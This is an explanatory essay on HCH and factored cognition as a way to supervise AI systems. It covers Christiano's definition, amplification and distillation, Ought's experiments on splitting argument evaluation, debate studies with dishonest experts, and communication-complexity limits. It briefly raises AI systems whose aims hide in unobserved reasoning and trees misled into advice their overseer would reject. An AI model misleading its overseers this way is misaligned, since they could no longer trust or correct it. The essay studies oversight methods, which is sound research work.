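# The limits of HCH-style decomposition: splitting a large task among people who each see only a piece

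## What is HCH, and why split a task among people who cannot see the whole?

HCH is an imagined arrangement for answering hard questions by splitting them among many people, each of whom sees only a small piece. For example, a group might have to judge whether a 300-page report makes a sound case for building a flood barrier, with no one allowed to read more than one page. One person reads page 41 and answers a question about the worst flood on record. Another reads page 212 and checks a sum. Other people, who read no pages at all, each use a handful of these answers to judge a chapter, and one last person turns the chapter judgements into a verdict. It is an open question whether that verdict could match the one a careful reader would reach after a month with the whole report. The question matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals for training and supervising AI systems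 depend on arrangements of this kind.

HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, defined it in January 2016 in *Humans Consulting HCH* (republished in 2018). He imagined a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had that same machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as a precise version of the vague idea of a person's "enlightened judgment". He said it had plenty of problems, but he knew of nothing better.

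The copies form a tree. At each node, one person receives a question, may ask subquestions, and returns an answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of such schemes by the San Francisco non-profit Ought, uses the example of 351 × 5,019. The person at the top, or root, can ask one copy for 300 × 5,019, another for 50 × 5,019 and a third for 1 × 5,019. If the first copy finds her piece too hard, she can ask a fourth for 3 × 5,019, get back 15,057 and add two zeros. The root receives 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, adds them, and returns 1,761,669. Only the root has to know why those three numbers belong together. People learn the rule for splitting a multiplication at school, but the root of the flood-barrier tree would have to invent a way to split the question.

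As Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment under Christiano's post, HCH is strictly a family of trees with two parameters: the person *h*, and the time *t* that each copy of that person has. A tree of hydrologists with a day each differs from a tree of schoolchildren with ten minutes each, so a claim about what "HCH" can do means little until someone specifies both. The time a copy spends waiting for the copies below it also can't count toward *t*, since otherwise the root's time limit would apply to the whole tree.

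Nobody can pause a real person until the answer to a subquestion arrives, so Ought preferred to swap people. One worker continues until she asks a subquestion, and when the answer arrives, a second worker takes over from her written notes. The second worker has no access to anything the first had in mind but did not write down.

Ought also wrote the scheme for a finite number of workers. Let H be a person with 15 minutes, x the task, and n the largest number of times that anyone may call on such a person. The plainest method is f(x, n) = H(x): one person answers and that is the end of it. A chain of three people, in which each one revises the notes of the last, is

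f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where the number counts the calls that remain and "init" is the blank page at the start. The tree is f(x, n) = H(x, H≤n), where H≤n stands for further copies of the worker, who can call on copies in turn, up to n calls in all. HCH is the limiting case with no bound on n. In practice each node would receive a budget of calls and decide how to share it among its subquestions.

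Without the bound, HCH might never produce an answer, because nothing in the definition obliges Hugh to do any work. If he passes every question on unchanged, so does each copy of him, and the questions are passed on forever. Vaniver, a commenter on the original post, replied to this worry with a strategy that does finish, in which each Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. A Hugh who faces a mathematical conjecture might see that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and hand out all three. The copy working on A might need Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy working on Aa might prove it directly. The strategy is wasteful, because copies in different branches could prove the same lemma thousands of times.

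If the questions do not keep getting smaller, the definition can have more than one solution. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined an answer that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into returning the same answer. A machine that always gave that answer would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition then has a whole class of solutions, and that someone would have to do work to rule out the bad ones. A finite tree avoids this ambiguity because the people in its bottom row have to answer without help.

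### Pointers and strong HCH

In the basic version, each node gets one question and gives one answer, both in plain text. This rules out many ordinary requests. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the transcript of a talk, gives the example of asking why the protagonist of a certain book crashed the car. Whoever answers needs the book, which is too long to include in the question.

Pointers remove this obstacle. A pointer is a reference to a text or an earlier answer, and a node can open it or pass it on unread. The root of the flood-barrier tree would hold a pointer to the report and hand out pointers to chapters. Someone with the first page of a chapter would also hold a pointer to the next page, which she could give to another copy. A tree could sort a list of a million entries this way, even though no one in it could read the whole list.

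Ought also expected that, with pointers, many workers would act much like a computer program, for example by applying an instruction to each item on a list without knowing what the instruction or the items are about. Pointers let large objects move through the tree without raising the bandwidth limit, the cap on how much any node may read.

Strong HCH also lets Hugh return to a copy he has already consulted and ask a follow-up question, and it lets his messages contain pointers to other copies. Ought, which credits the idea to strong HCH, writes @1 for a copy that has received no messages, @2 for the same copy after one message, and @3 for the same copy after two. Hugh can go back to any of these states. For example, he can return to @2 and ask something different, as though the second message had never arrived. Real people can't be rewound like this, so Ought again used a fresh person for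 each message and gave that person the written record.

The strong version may not split the task at all. If one copy remembers everything and Hugh can prompt it as often as he likes, he can give it the whole question and keep telling it to continue. One person then does the whole job over a very long time, and the tree is unnecessary. Using a fresh worker for each message mostly prevents this, because only text carries over between messages, but for the same reason it makes the follow-ups less like a conversation. The 2016 post defines the basic version, but Christiano later came to use "HCH" on its own for the strong one, so the name can mean either in the literature.

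### Why record short pieces of work?

Suppose an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that no one can follow. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that people can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could have done for them. He had earlier said, in a research project summary published by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, that human control over every decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable.

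The people in this story lack a supervisor who shares their aims and can follow the argument. HCH describes one, an ordinary person with an enormous amount of help from people just like her. Nobody can build the whole system, but researchers can collect examples of the small tasks within it. They can record what a person reads and does while working on a small question for 15 minutes and train a model to do the same, whereas they have no such record of a person thinking for a thousand years.

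This is also why workers are deliberately kept from seeing the whole task. As Ought explained, if a different person handles each piece, and each has only a few minutes, no hidden understanding can build up in anyone's head. Everything one step passes to the next is written down, so a model can learn from it and a person can inspect it. The usual way of training AI rewards good results without observing the reasoning, and Ought worried that a system's aims lie in that reasoning. In a system built from recorded steps, a bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a better place to start. It also expected short messages to reduce one class of security weakness.

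The tree is far too big to run. If every node asks three subquestions, the tenth level below the root has 59,049 nodes, and each further level has three times as many as the one above it. Christiano addresses this with a training procedure, iterated distillation and amplification, which alternates between two steps.

Amplification makes a person or model more capable by letting them consult copies of an assistant. At first, the assistants are other people. The group gives better answers than one person working alone, but takes longer.

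Distillation trains a single model to directly give the answers the group would give. The model is fast, and if training goes well, it is nearly as good as the group.

The next round of amplification uses copies of this model as the assistants. In Ought's illustration, the new tree has perhaps three nodes, like the first, but each assistant is as capable as the entire first tree. After n rounds, a small tree of fast models stands in for a tree with n levels of people. The procedure would approach HCH if no round of distillation lost anything, which is a large assumption. Ought thought some domains would almost certainly resist efficient distillation.

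Christiano described several versions that someone could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a score, here given by a human who can consult the system. A third uses a prediction market. None can be more capable than the learner or market inside it, and he did not know whether any would be equally capable. He guessed that the reinforcement learning version probably could be and that the other two probably could not. Ought came to a similar view, writing in later notes on its talk that distillation would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive.

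A reader of that talk objected that the distilled model learns only from the question and answer at the root, not from the small steps in between. On this view, it would take much less work to have a few experts reason together in the normal way and train the model on their answers. The objection seems right for questions that a few experts can answer well. The case for splitting therefore has to rest on questions too large for any such group, where there is no easier way to get answers to train on.

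### The factored cognition hypothesis

All this assumes that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. Factored cognition means doing a complex mental task through many small, mostly independent pieces of work by people who know little about the rest of the task. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this is possible for essentially every task that matters. Ought presented the hypothesis as a research question with a modest form and an ambitious one. The modest question is whether a tree of short pieces of work can match what one person can do by working for a long time. The ambitious question is whether a large enough tree can outdo every other systematic way of solving problems.

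A tree with pointers can run any algorithm, because each node can carry out one step of a simple universal computer. This shows only that the tree could execute the right program if it had one. In HCH, people with 15 minutes each would still have to come up with that program. Ought thought decomposition might fail at this step, and that the hardest cases would be those where people normally build up concepts over weeks, such as a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. Whether people working so briefly can replace that kind of learning remains in dispute.

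A tree's capability is separate from its faithfulness to what the person wants. A tree might be perfectly faithful but useless, or it might solve very hard problems and still return advice that Hugh would reject if he understood it, perhaps because an answer deep in the tree misled the people above. Christiano saw a tension between capability and faithfulness, because when the human is more guarded about what he accepts from his copies, the system can do less but is more likely to reflect his interests. Capability is the more basic issue, since there is little point in making a supervisor faithful if it cannot follow the argument. It is also easier to test, because an experimenter can set a problem with a known answer and see whether the tree finds it.

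Crowdsourcing already divides mental work among many strangers hired online. The University of Maryland lecture slides *Crowdsourcing* recommend it for a "short, simple task" that somebody wants done at scale, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative. The person who pays splits up the task, knows what the labels are for, and puts them together herself. In HCH, the workers split the task at every level, and the person at the root knows the purpose of the work but sees almost none of its details. Crowdworkers are also less isolated than HCH nodes, since they help one another find good tasks and reputable employers.

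A firm is even less like HCH. Its employees may see only part of the work, but they know what the company is making. They stay for years, learn from mistakes and can ask colleagues what a request meant. A node in the basic version has only its question, a few minutes and the copies it chooses to consult.

Ought tested factored cognition on people between 2018 and 2020. Christiano, the idea's author, sat on its board with Owain Evans, another AI safety researcher. In a July 2018 progress report, Ought described its aim as answering difficult questions with workers "who don't know the big picture", and announced a $525,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project. By then it had built two prototypes: Mosaic, a web application for editing trees of questions and answers, and Patchwork, a command-line program meant to support several users and automation.

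Ought had not yet run a serious experiment. In its only trials, which were informal, a single user filled in the whole tree and so remembered the other nodes while writing each one. Ought therefore planned to bring in about five participants, with a manager handing out the pieces, to find out how much harder the work becomes when each person sees only their own piece.

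## What is lost when each person sees only a fragment?

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment in which each participant judged part of an argument about a text without seeing the text or the rest of the argument. In this approach, called factored evaluation, several people each check part of an answer that someone else produced. Ought had tried a version with judges and rival experts in 2019. The texts in the 2020 experiment were film reviews from the critic Roger Ebert's website. Each review is about a page long, so one person could read it all and determine the right answer, which Ought could then compare with the group's verdict.

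For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and Ought treated the expert's judgment as the correct answer. The same expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and supporting each one with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

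Each judge looked at one step. One judge might see a subclaim, the quotations for it and the rebuttals, and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. This rule suits a supervisor who would rather reject a sound argument than accept an unsound one, and Ought said it cared most about keeping false claims out.

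Ought prepared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they saw it with quotations. Depth 2 added subclaims between the claim and the quotations, with an average of 4.2 steps per tree. The main analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

### The results depend heavily on the settings

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to pick a side, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Ought wanted this result because any later success would then have to come from the evidence.

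Ought needed two settings to turn several judges' probabilities into a pass or a fail. One is a percentile, which determines how much weight the sceptics get. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The other is the pass mark that this figure has to exceed. Ought chose both after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to pass as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right. The first three rows below use the fitted settings, and the other three show depth 2 under different ones.

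| Depth | Percentile | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At depth 2, ten true claims and one false one passed. Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 0.51, so the depth-2 judgments gave only nine more correct verdicts out of 49. Fitting alone can produce perfect precision. It did so at depth 0, where people knew nothing about the reviews, because Ought could pick a setting at which only two claims passed and both happened to be true. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 added one true claim and removed one false one. Ought did not regard that as a clear difference, and some depth-2 judges also had more text to read.

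With the median judge and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 falls to 0.55, no better than with the bare claims. The settings matter this much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average answer was above 50% for most steps, even where the claim was false. Some true claims looked obviously true to every judge, but no false claim looked obviously false to all of them. This is presumably why the best setting at depth 2 uses nearly the lowest answer any judge gave.

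The judges' ratings still carried some signal, since nine of the false claims had at least one step rated very weak (below 25% at the 25th percentile), compared with one of the true claims. Evans (2020) shared the findings on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that they were not very conclusive and that he could find no follow-up. Conditions were also fairly favorable to the method. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, were told to choose ones that a depth-2 tree would support well, and stayed close to the text. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree, which may have given them context they were not supposed to have.

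So the totals don't show whether splitting works, but the individual mistakes are more informative. Ought reviewed them using the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, and listed nine false claims that had passed and twelve true ones that had failed.

### A correction too long to quote

Sometimes a quotation makes a false claim look likely, and the rest of the review shows that the claim is wrong. Ought wrote this with S for the claim, q for the quotation and t for the full text:

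P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The second expert could see the problem, but a rebuttal could include only 200 characters of the review, and no excerpt that short was enough to show the correction. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough, but in others the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Ought's example is the claim that "the film features a group of high-school activists", made about *The East* (2013), in which a private investigator infiltrates an anarchist cell. Two quotations supported the claim: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The critic meant that the characters are immature adults, and the line about rich kids describes a cliché about activism that he accuses the film of repeating. Someone who has only the two quotations could easily think the characters are teenagers.

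The reviewer never gives the characters' ages, because no reader of the review would need them. He mentions that the group's medic trained at Stanford and used to be an aid worker, that another member is an expert hacker, and that the group lives in a run-down mansion in the woods and plots revenge on a drug company. Anyone who reads all these details stops thinking of a high school without noticing that they had to rule it out. The line about the medic would fit into 200 characters, but a judge who saw only that line could take him for the one adult in a group of teenagers.

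Some arithmetic shows why part of a correction helps so little. To lower the claim's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the rest of the review has to move the odds from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 13.5. If it does so through five independent clues of equal strength, each clue shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.7, and a judge who sees only one of them still gives the claim a 47% chance.

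Ought counted ambiguous or figurative language of this kind in three of the nine false claims that passed, so it was not the most common problem. It may be the most serious one for HCH, because it can happen without anyone making a mistake. The quotations were genuine, the judges read them sensibly, and the expert who knew the claims were false had no way to tell them. A higher character limit would have stopped some of these claims from passing, but 200 characters is already 4% of a 5,000-character review, while one page of the 300-page flood-barrier report is only a third of 1%.

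### Missing evidence that no judge noticed

In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence. One claim was that a critic was glad the political message of a film banned in China had reached the rest of the world. The subclaims were that the critic stresses the film's view of Chinese history, stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

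None of these subclaims shows that the critic was glad about the political message, though they look like a good case. He was glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had all four subclaims in front of them and could have spotted the gap, so this was partly human error. Ought also blamed the complexity of the individual steps. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and the review contains no statement that the argument is missing something.

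Language models show a similar weakness even when they have the whole source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omitted fact, where 0.5 is chance. People may be better at this, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But those doctors were experts reviewing a familiar kind of document, whereas a person in an HCH-style decomposition may be new to the material and see only a few lines of it.

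### A tone that no single sentence carries

Splitting can also make a true claim look unsupported. Ought's example is a paragraph from a review of *I Don't Feel at Home in This World Anymore* (2017). The critic lists the indignities that the heroine, Ruth, puts up with, including a racist at the nursing home where Ruth works, a man in a pickup truck that spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her new book. The critic says little about the film's quality in any one sentence, yet anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the critic likes it.

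Suppose an expert has to support the claim that the critic likes the film, using only a few short quotations from the paragraph. A judge who receives a line about a pickup truck will wonder how it relates to the claim. The expert could instead quote the critic's statement elsewhere in the review that the film is worth seeing, but a subtler critic might not have written anything that could be quoted as support.

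Ought found that the evidence was ambiguous or indirect for six of the twelve true claims that failed, and that experts' mistakes, such as overly specific subclaims, contributed to eight of the twelve failures. Some of these claims would therefore succeed with better experts, without any change to the scheme.

### Knowing what to pass on and what to ask for

Suppose page 41 of the flood-barrier report gives the worst flood on record as 4.8 metres but, according to a note on page 260, the river gauge read half a metre too low until 1970. The person with page 41 returns the figure because it looks clear, and the person with page 260 leaves out the note because they have no reason to think anyone needs it. Both have done their work properly, but the barrier ends up half a metre too low because neither saw the other's page.

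To prevent this, the person who handed out page 41 would have had to know about the gauge already and mention it. In general, whoever divides a task must know which context matters to each piece, and often the only way to find out is to understand the whole. Ought's experts understood the whole because they had read the review. In HCH the root may have read nothing, so the experiment tested an easier version of the problem, in which someone knew what was missing and only had to communicate it. Language models that summarise a book piece by piece can lose context in the same way.

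A person who sees only a fragment could make up for a badly divided task if she noticed that something was missing. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) suggests that people often don't notice. Its 1,261 participants read about a school that was running out of water and recommended whether to merge it with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

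People who read only the arguments for merging, or only those against, rated their information as just as adequate as people who read both. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65. Among people who read both sides, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the case for it and about 23% of those who read only the case against. When some of the participants who had read one side later read the other, their overall support for merging returned to roughly the level of the fully informed group.

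The comparison with HCH is imperfect, because these participants had no particular reason to suspect that there was more to read. A person in HCH would know that she holds a fragment, as Ought's judges did, but it isn't clear how much this helps. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether language models can detect omitted text, found that models did substantially better when placeholders marked the gaps. Someone who cuts up a report could mark the gaps too, but the person with page 41 already knows that the other 299 pages are missing. She needs to know whether any of those pages would change her answer, and a marker doesn't show that.

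### Would larger trees help?

Ought proposed addressing several of these failures with a larger tree and simpler steps. It hoped that a tree of depth 5 would reliably settle many more claims than one of depth 2. The experiment gives little direct support for this, since depth 2 did only slightly better than depth 1, though Ought noted that the two depths may have been too close to show a difference.

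The claim about the film banned in China is a good candidate for this remedy. Someone could split it into three requirements: that the critic was glad, that he was glad because the film was spreading, and that he wanted people to see its political message. A judge given only the last requirement would look for support among the subclaims and find none. Someone could make this list from the claim alone, without reading the review.

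Fox and colleagues found that a similar change helped their language models. They had the model list the facts in the transcript and check the medical note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing from the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes, and a more cautious version caught 24.6% with 2.7% false alarms. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions, but the original judges had not flagged such notes reliably more often than complete ones. Making the list required going through the whole transcript, and a tree working on a long text would have to split up that job as well.

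With more steps, an expert could also address Ruth's indignities. One subclaim could be that the critic describes them with sympathy, and another that he expects his readers to recognise them. It is hard to say whether a judge who reads several such descriptions gets the same impression as someone who reads the paragraph, because part of the effect comes from one incident following another.

For *The East*, extra subclaims would help only if they supported the rebuttal, since the judges already found the high-school claim too plausible. A second expert could use separate branches to show that one activist has a degree and another is a skilled hacker, and a judge higher up could conclude that they are adults. This would work in Ought's experiment because the second expert had read the review and knew what to look for. A larger tree offers more ways to pass on such knowledge, but it still needs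 a participant who has it.

### Rebuttals in the expert's own words

The second expert could have refuted the high-school claim by explaining in one sentence that these people are adults and that the critic calls them kids as an insult, but Ought's rules did not allow it. A judge can trust quotations more than explanations, because an expert arguing for a false claim can write anything. Ought therefore proposed that rebuttals be claims, each with its own quotations and open to further rebuttal.

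In HCH itself this is less of a problem, because the copies are on the same side and already answer in their own words. When the experts may be dishonest, the evidence is mixed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers. Extracts picked out by a writer made them more accurate. Adding the writers' own arguments for each answer gave no clear further benefit, and people did best with the extracts alone. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added written counter-arguments. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the extracts, a difference that was not statistically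 significant.

A longer exchange did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where judges could not read the story. Two experts who had read it argued for rival answers over several rounds, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The researchers chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so this is close to the problem with *The East*. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

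The studies differ in too many ways to show which change explains their different results. The chance to ask questions may be part of the reason, since a judge who can write "how old are these people?" doesn't need an expert to guess what confuses her. But these judges also followed the whole argument, which factored evaluation doesn't allow.

In 46% of their remaining mistakes, the honest expert had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing her mind. So even when experts could use their own words, they did not always know what the judge needed, and judges sometimes failed to realize that they needed more information.

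### Pointers

A pointer to the review would let a judge open the text around a quotation. For *The East*, she would see from the surrounding paragraph that the critic was talking about a cliché. Similarly, in the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, readers could click on an extract to go to its place in the story. People with these extracts did better than people with the story alone, though we can't tell from the experiment how much the links helped and how much the extracts did.

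Research on irony suggests that people look at more context when they have the option. *Effectiveness of Data-Driven Induction of Semantic Spaces and Traditional Classifiers* (2019) describes a 2014 study by Wallace and colleagues in which three students labelled Reddit comments as ironic or not. The students could call up earlier comments and related pages, and the researchers recorded when they did so and whether it changed their minds. According to *The Role of Conversation Context for Sarcasm Detection in Online Interactions* (2017), the added context let people recognise sarcasm they had otherwise missed.

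It is harder to know which part of the context to open. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) reports a test in which five people read a message and a sarcastic reply, and picked the sentence or sentences that had triggered the reply. All five made exactly the same selection in only 3% of cases. Exact agreement is a strict test, but these people could read the whole message, while someone following pointers has to choose what to open before reading anything.

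A pointer also gives a judge no indication of when to use it. Participants in the study by Gehlbach and colleagues were fairly curious, rating their desire to read a second article at 70 out of 100 on average. But if curiosity alone led every judge to open every pointer, each would read the whole text, and splitting the task would serve no purpose.

A tree can divide this reading among its members. A 5,000-character review splits into 13 pieces of up to 400 characters. A judge who wonders about the word "kids" could send each piece to a different copy and ask whether it shows how old the activists are. One copy would report a man who trained at Stanford, another would report an expert hacker, and the judge would have her correction after reading only a few lines. This is probably the best reply to the problem of scattered context, and it works well once someone has asked the right question.

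The word "kids" is vague enough that a careful judge might well ask about it. The figure of 4.8 metres on page 41 gives its reader no such reason to ask. She could only ask a general question, such as whether anything else in the report changes how she should read the number. The copy with page 260 would then have to realise that a note about a gauge matters to a flood record, which is at least possible. But if the correction appeared only when someone read pages 75 and 260 together, no single copy would find it.

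In its taxonomy of such schemes, Ought also considered letting a node look at the tree itself. A node unsure which unit of measurement would be most useful could start a small investigation of the questions above her to learn what the answer is for. Other nodes could examine the finished tree for failures that nobody inside it had noticed. But a large tree is too big for one person to read, so its members would have to inspect it in pieces. Ought feared that this would be difficult for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in pieces, and that a group might need to overcome those difficulties before the method could help with them.

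## Which tasks can be split into self-contained pieces, and which cannot?

Some tasks can be split entirely into self-contained pieces, which people can do correctly without knowing the larger task. One example is counting how often the word "window" appears in a 300-page novel. Each of 300 readers counts the word on one page, ten people add thirty counts each, and one more person adds the ten totals. None of them needs to know what the novel is about or why anyone wants the count.

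Finding two pages that contradict each other is harder. The 300 pages form 44,850 pairs (300 × 299 / 2), and in the worst case someone has to compare every pair. Each comparison is still self-contained, because it requires reading only those two pages, but some contradictions involve three pages. Suppose we read on page 12 that Anna's birthday is in July, on page 90 that she has spent her whole life in Oslo, and on page 250 that she celebrated her birthday in deep snow. Any two of these pages are consistent, so finding the contradiction requires reading all three together, and there are 4,455,100 sets of three.

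Now suppose the question is whether the narrator is reliable. On page 40 he says he spent the evening at home. That is an alibi if he is honest and evidence of a lie if he is covering something up. The reader with page 40 can't tell which, and the other readers have the same problem with their own pages. To interpret a page, each reader would need to know whether the narrator is reliable, which is the question their readings were supposed to answer.

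The root could get around some of this by asking every reader for two reports, one that assumes the narrator is honest and one that assumes he isn't, and then seeing which set fits together better. That only doubles the work, but someone would have to think of each doubt first. If there were ten separate doubts, such as whether the narrator remembers dates correctly or whether his brother exists, covering every combination would take 1,024 reports per page.

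### How many bits must people exchange?

Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, makes some of these differences precise. Yao (1979), in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, imagined two people, one who knows a number *i* and one who knows a number *j*, who want to compute a yes-or-no function *f*(*i*, *j*). They take turns sending one bit at a time, following a procedure they agreed on beforehand. The communication complexity of *f* is the number of bits that the best procedure needs on its worst inputs. For example, one bit is enough to find out whether *i* + *j* is odd, since the first person only has to reveal whether *i* is odd.

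The measure does not count how much thinking the two people do. If each person's input is *n* bits long, they never need to exchange many more than *n* bits, because one of them can send her whole input to the other. The question is which functions can be computed with far fewer.

Checking whether two texts are identical takes little communication if the two people holding them can toss coins. Suppose each has a printing of the novel, about 4.8 million bits of text. They toss a coin for every position in the text, and both see the results. The first person counts the ones in her text at the positions where the coin came up heads and announces whether the count is odd. The second person does the same with his text and compares. If the texts are identical, the answers always match. If the texts differ anywhere, the answers disagree half the time, because the coin at any one differing position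 is equally likely to make them match or disagree. Repeating this 20 times with new tosses takes 20 bits of communication and reduces the chance of missing a difference to about one in a million.

Without randomness, the same task takes the full *n* bits. If a procedure used fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than possible texts, so for some two different texts, *x* and *y*, the conversation would be the same whether both people held *x* or both held *y*. They would also have that conversation if one held *x* and the other held *y*, and would wrongly conclude that their texts were equal.

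Set disjointness still takes a lot of communication even when people can flip coins to make random choices. In this problem, each person has a set of items from a list of *n*, and they want to know whether their sets have any item in common. The search for contradictions includes this problem as a special case. Suppose the first half of the novel only asserts facts from a list of *n* possible facts and the second half only denies them. The halves contradict each other exactly when some fact is both asserted and denied.

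*The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (Håstad and Wigderson, 2007) traces the result from 1986, when Babai, Frankl and Simon showed that the two people need at least on the order of √*n* bits. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger raised this to the order of *n* in 1992, and Razborov found a simpler proof the same year. So in the worst case, no method improves on having one person send her whole set by more than a constant factor.

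Two people need less communication to check whether their sets overlap if the sets are small. Håstad and Wigderson proved that if each person has *k* items, they need only on the order of *k* bits, however long the list of possible items is. The two people share a sequence of random subsets of the list. Alice finds the first subset that contains all her items and sends its position in the sequence, which takes about as many bits as she has items. Bob can then discard any of his items outside that subset, since Alice can't have them. If they have nothing in common, this usually removes about half his items. They swap roles and repeat, and because the sets keep shrinking, the total stays proportional to *k*. Two pages that each make 20 factual claims can therefore be compared with little communication, even if there are billions of different claims a novel could contain.

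The bound grows with the number of people. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) considers *k* people who each hold a set drawn from *n* possible items and send private messages to one another to find out whether any item is in all *k* sets. It proves that the total communication must be on the order of *n* × *k* bits, as much as if everyone sent their whole set. For the novel, finding out whether any of 100 characters appears on all 300 pages would take about 30,000 bits. This is the worst case, and an actual novel may be easier. If page 1 mentions only two characters, the other 299 readers each need to report on just those two.

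### What the bounds mean for a tree

A tree of people can do a task even when the total amount of information is large. If the task is to find a character who appears on every page of a book, each reader could send up a list of 100 yes-or-no answers, one for each character. The person above could combine two lists into one, marking yes only for characters with a yes in both, and pass it on. No message would be longer than 100 bits, and nine levels would cover the whole book. The bandwidth limit applies to each person separately, so it blocks a task only when some message has to be too long for one person.

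Even then, asking more questions may make the messages smaller. If there are 10,000 possible facts, a list of them may exceed the bandwidth limit. The root could instead start a separate branch for each fact and ask whether any page asserts it and whether any page denies it. Each answer would be a single bit, but people would have to read each page up to 10,000 times.

The lower bounds hold even for people with unlimited powers of thought, so they also hold for the people in HCH. The procedures that need little communication are harder to apply to HCH, because Yao's two people know exactly which function they are computing and have agreed in advance on what to send. In the search for contradictions, the readers have no list of possible facts in standard wording. One page may say that Anna "never learned to drive" and another that she "left the engine running", and someone has to notice that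 these phrases concern the same fact. Nobody knows how to write down the function for the narrator's reliability.

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to groups of language models. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests models that each hold part of the data, and sorts its tasks into three levels by how much communication the best procedure needs. This sorting is meant to let researchers attribute failures to the demands of coordination instead of an arbitrary choice of tasks. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many models a task needs and how much they must communicate, and finds tradeoffs between the number of models and the bandwidth.

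### Raw computing power is not the limit

A tree with pointers can run any program that someone supplies. Ought tested this with Affable, which research engineer Derek Elkins wrote as a successor to Ought's Patchwork prototype. Affable stores what a person does to answer a question and reuses it whenever the same situation comes up, so the stored actions gradually form a program.

Elkins tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which people can write any computation using only functions. For example, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it is given. He asked Affable what two small expressions evaluate to:

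(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

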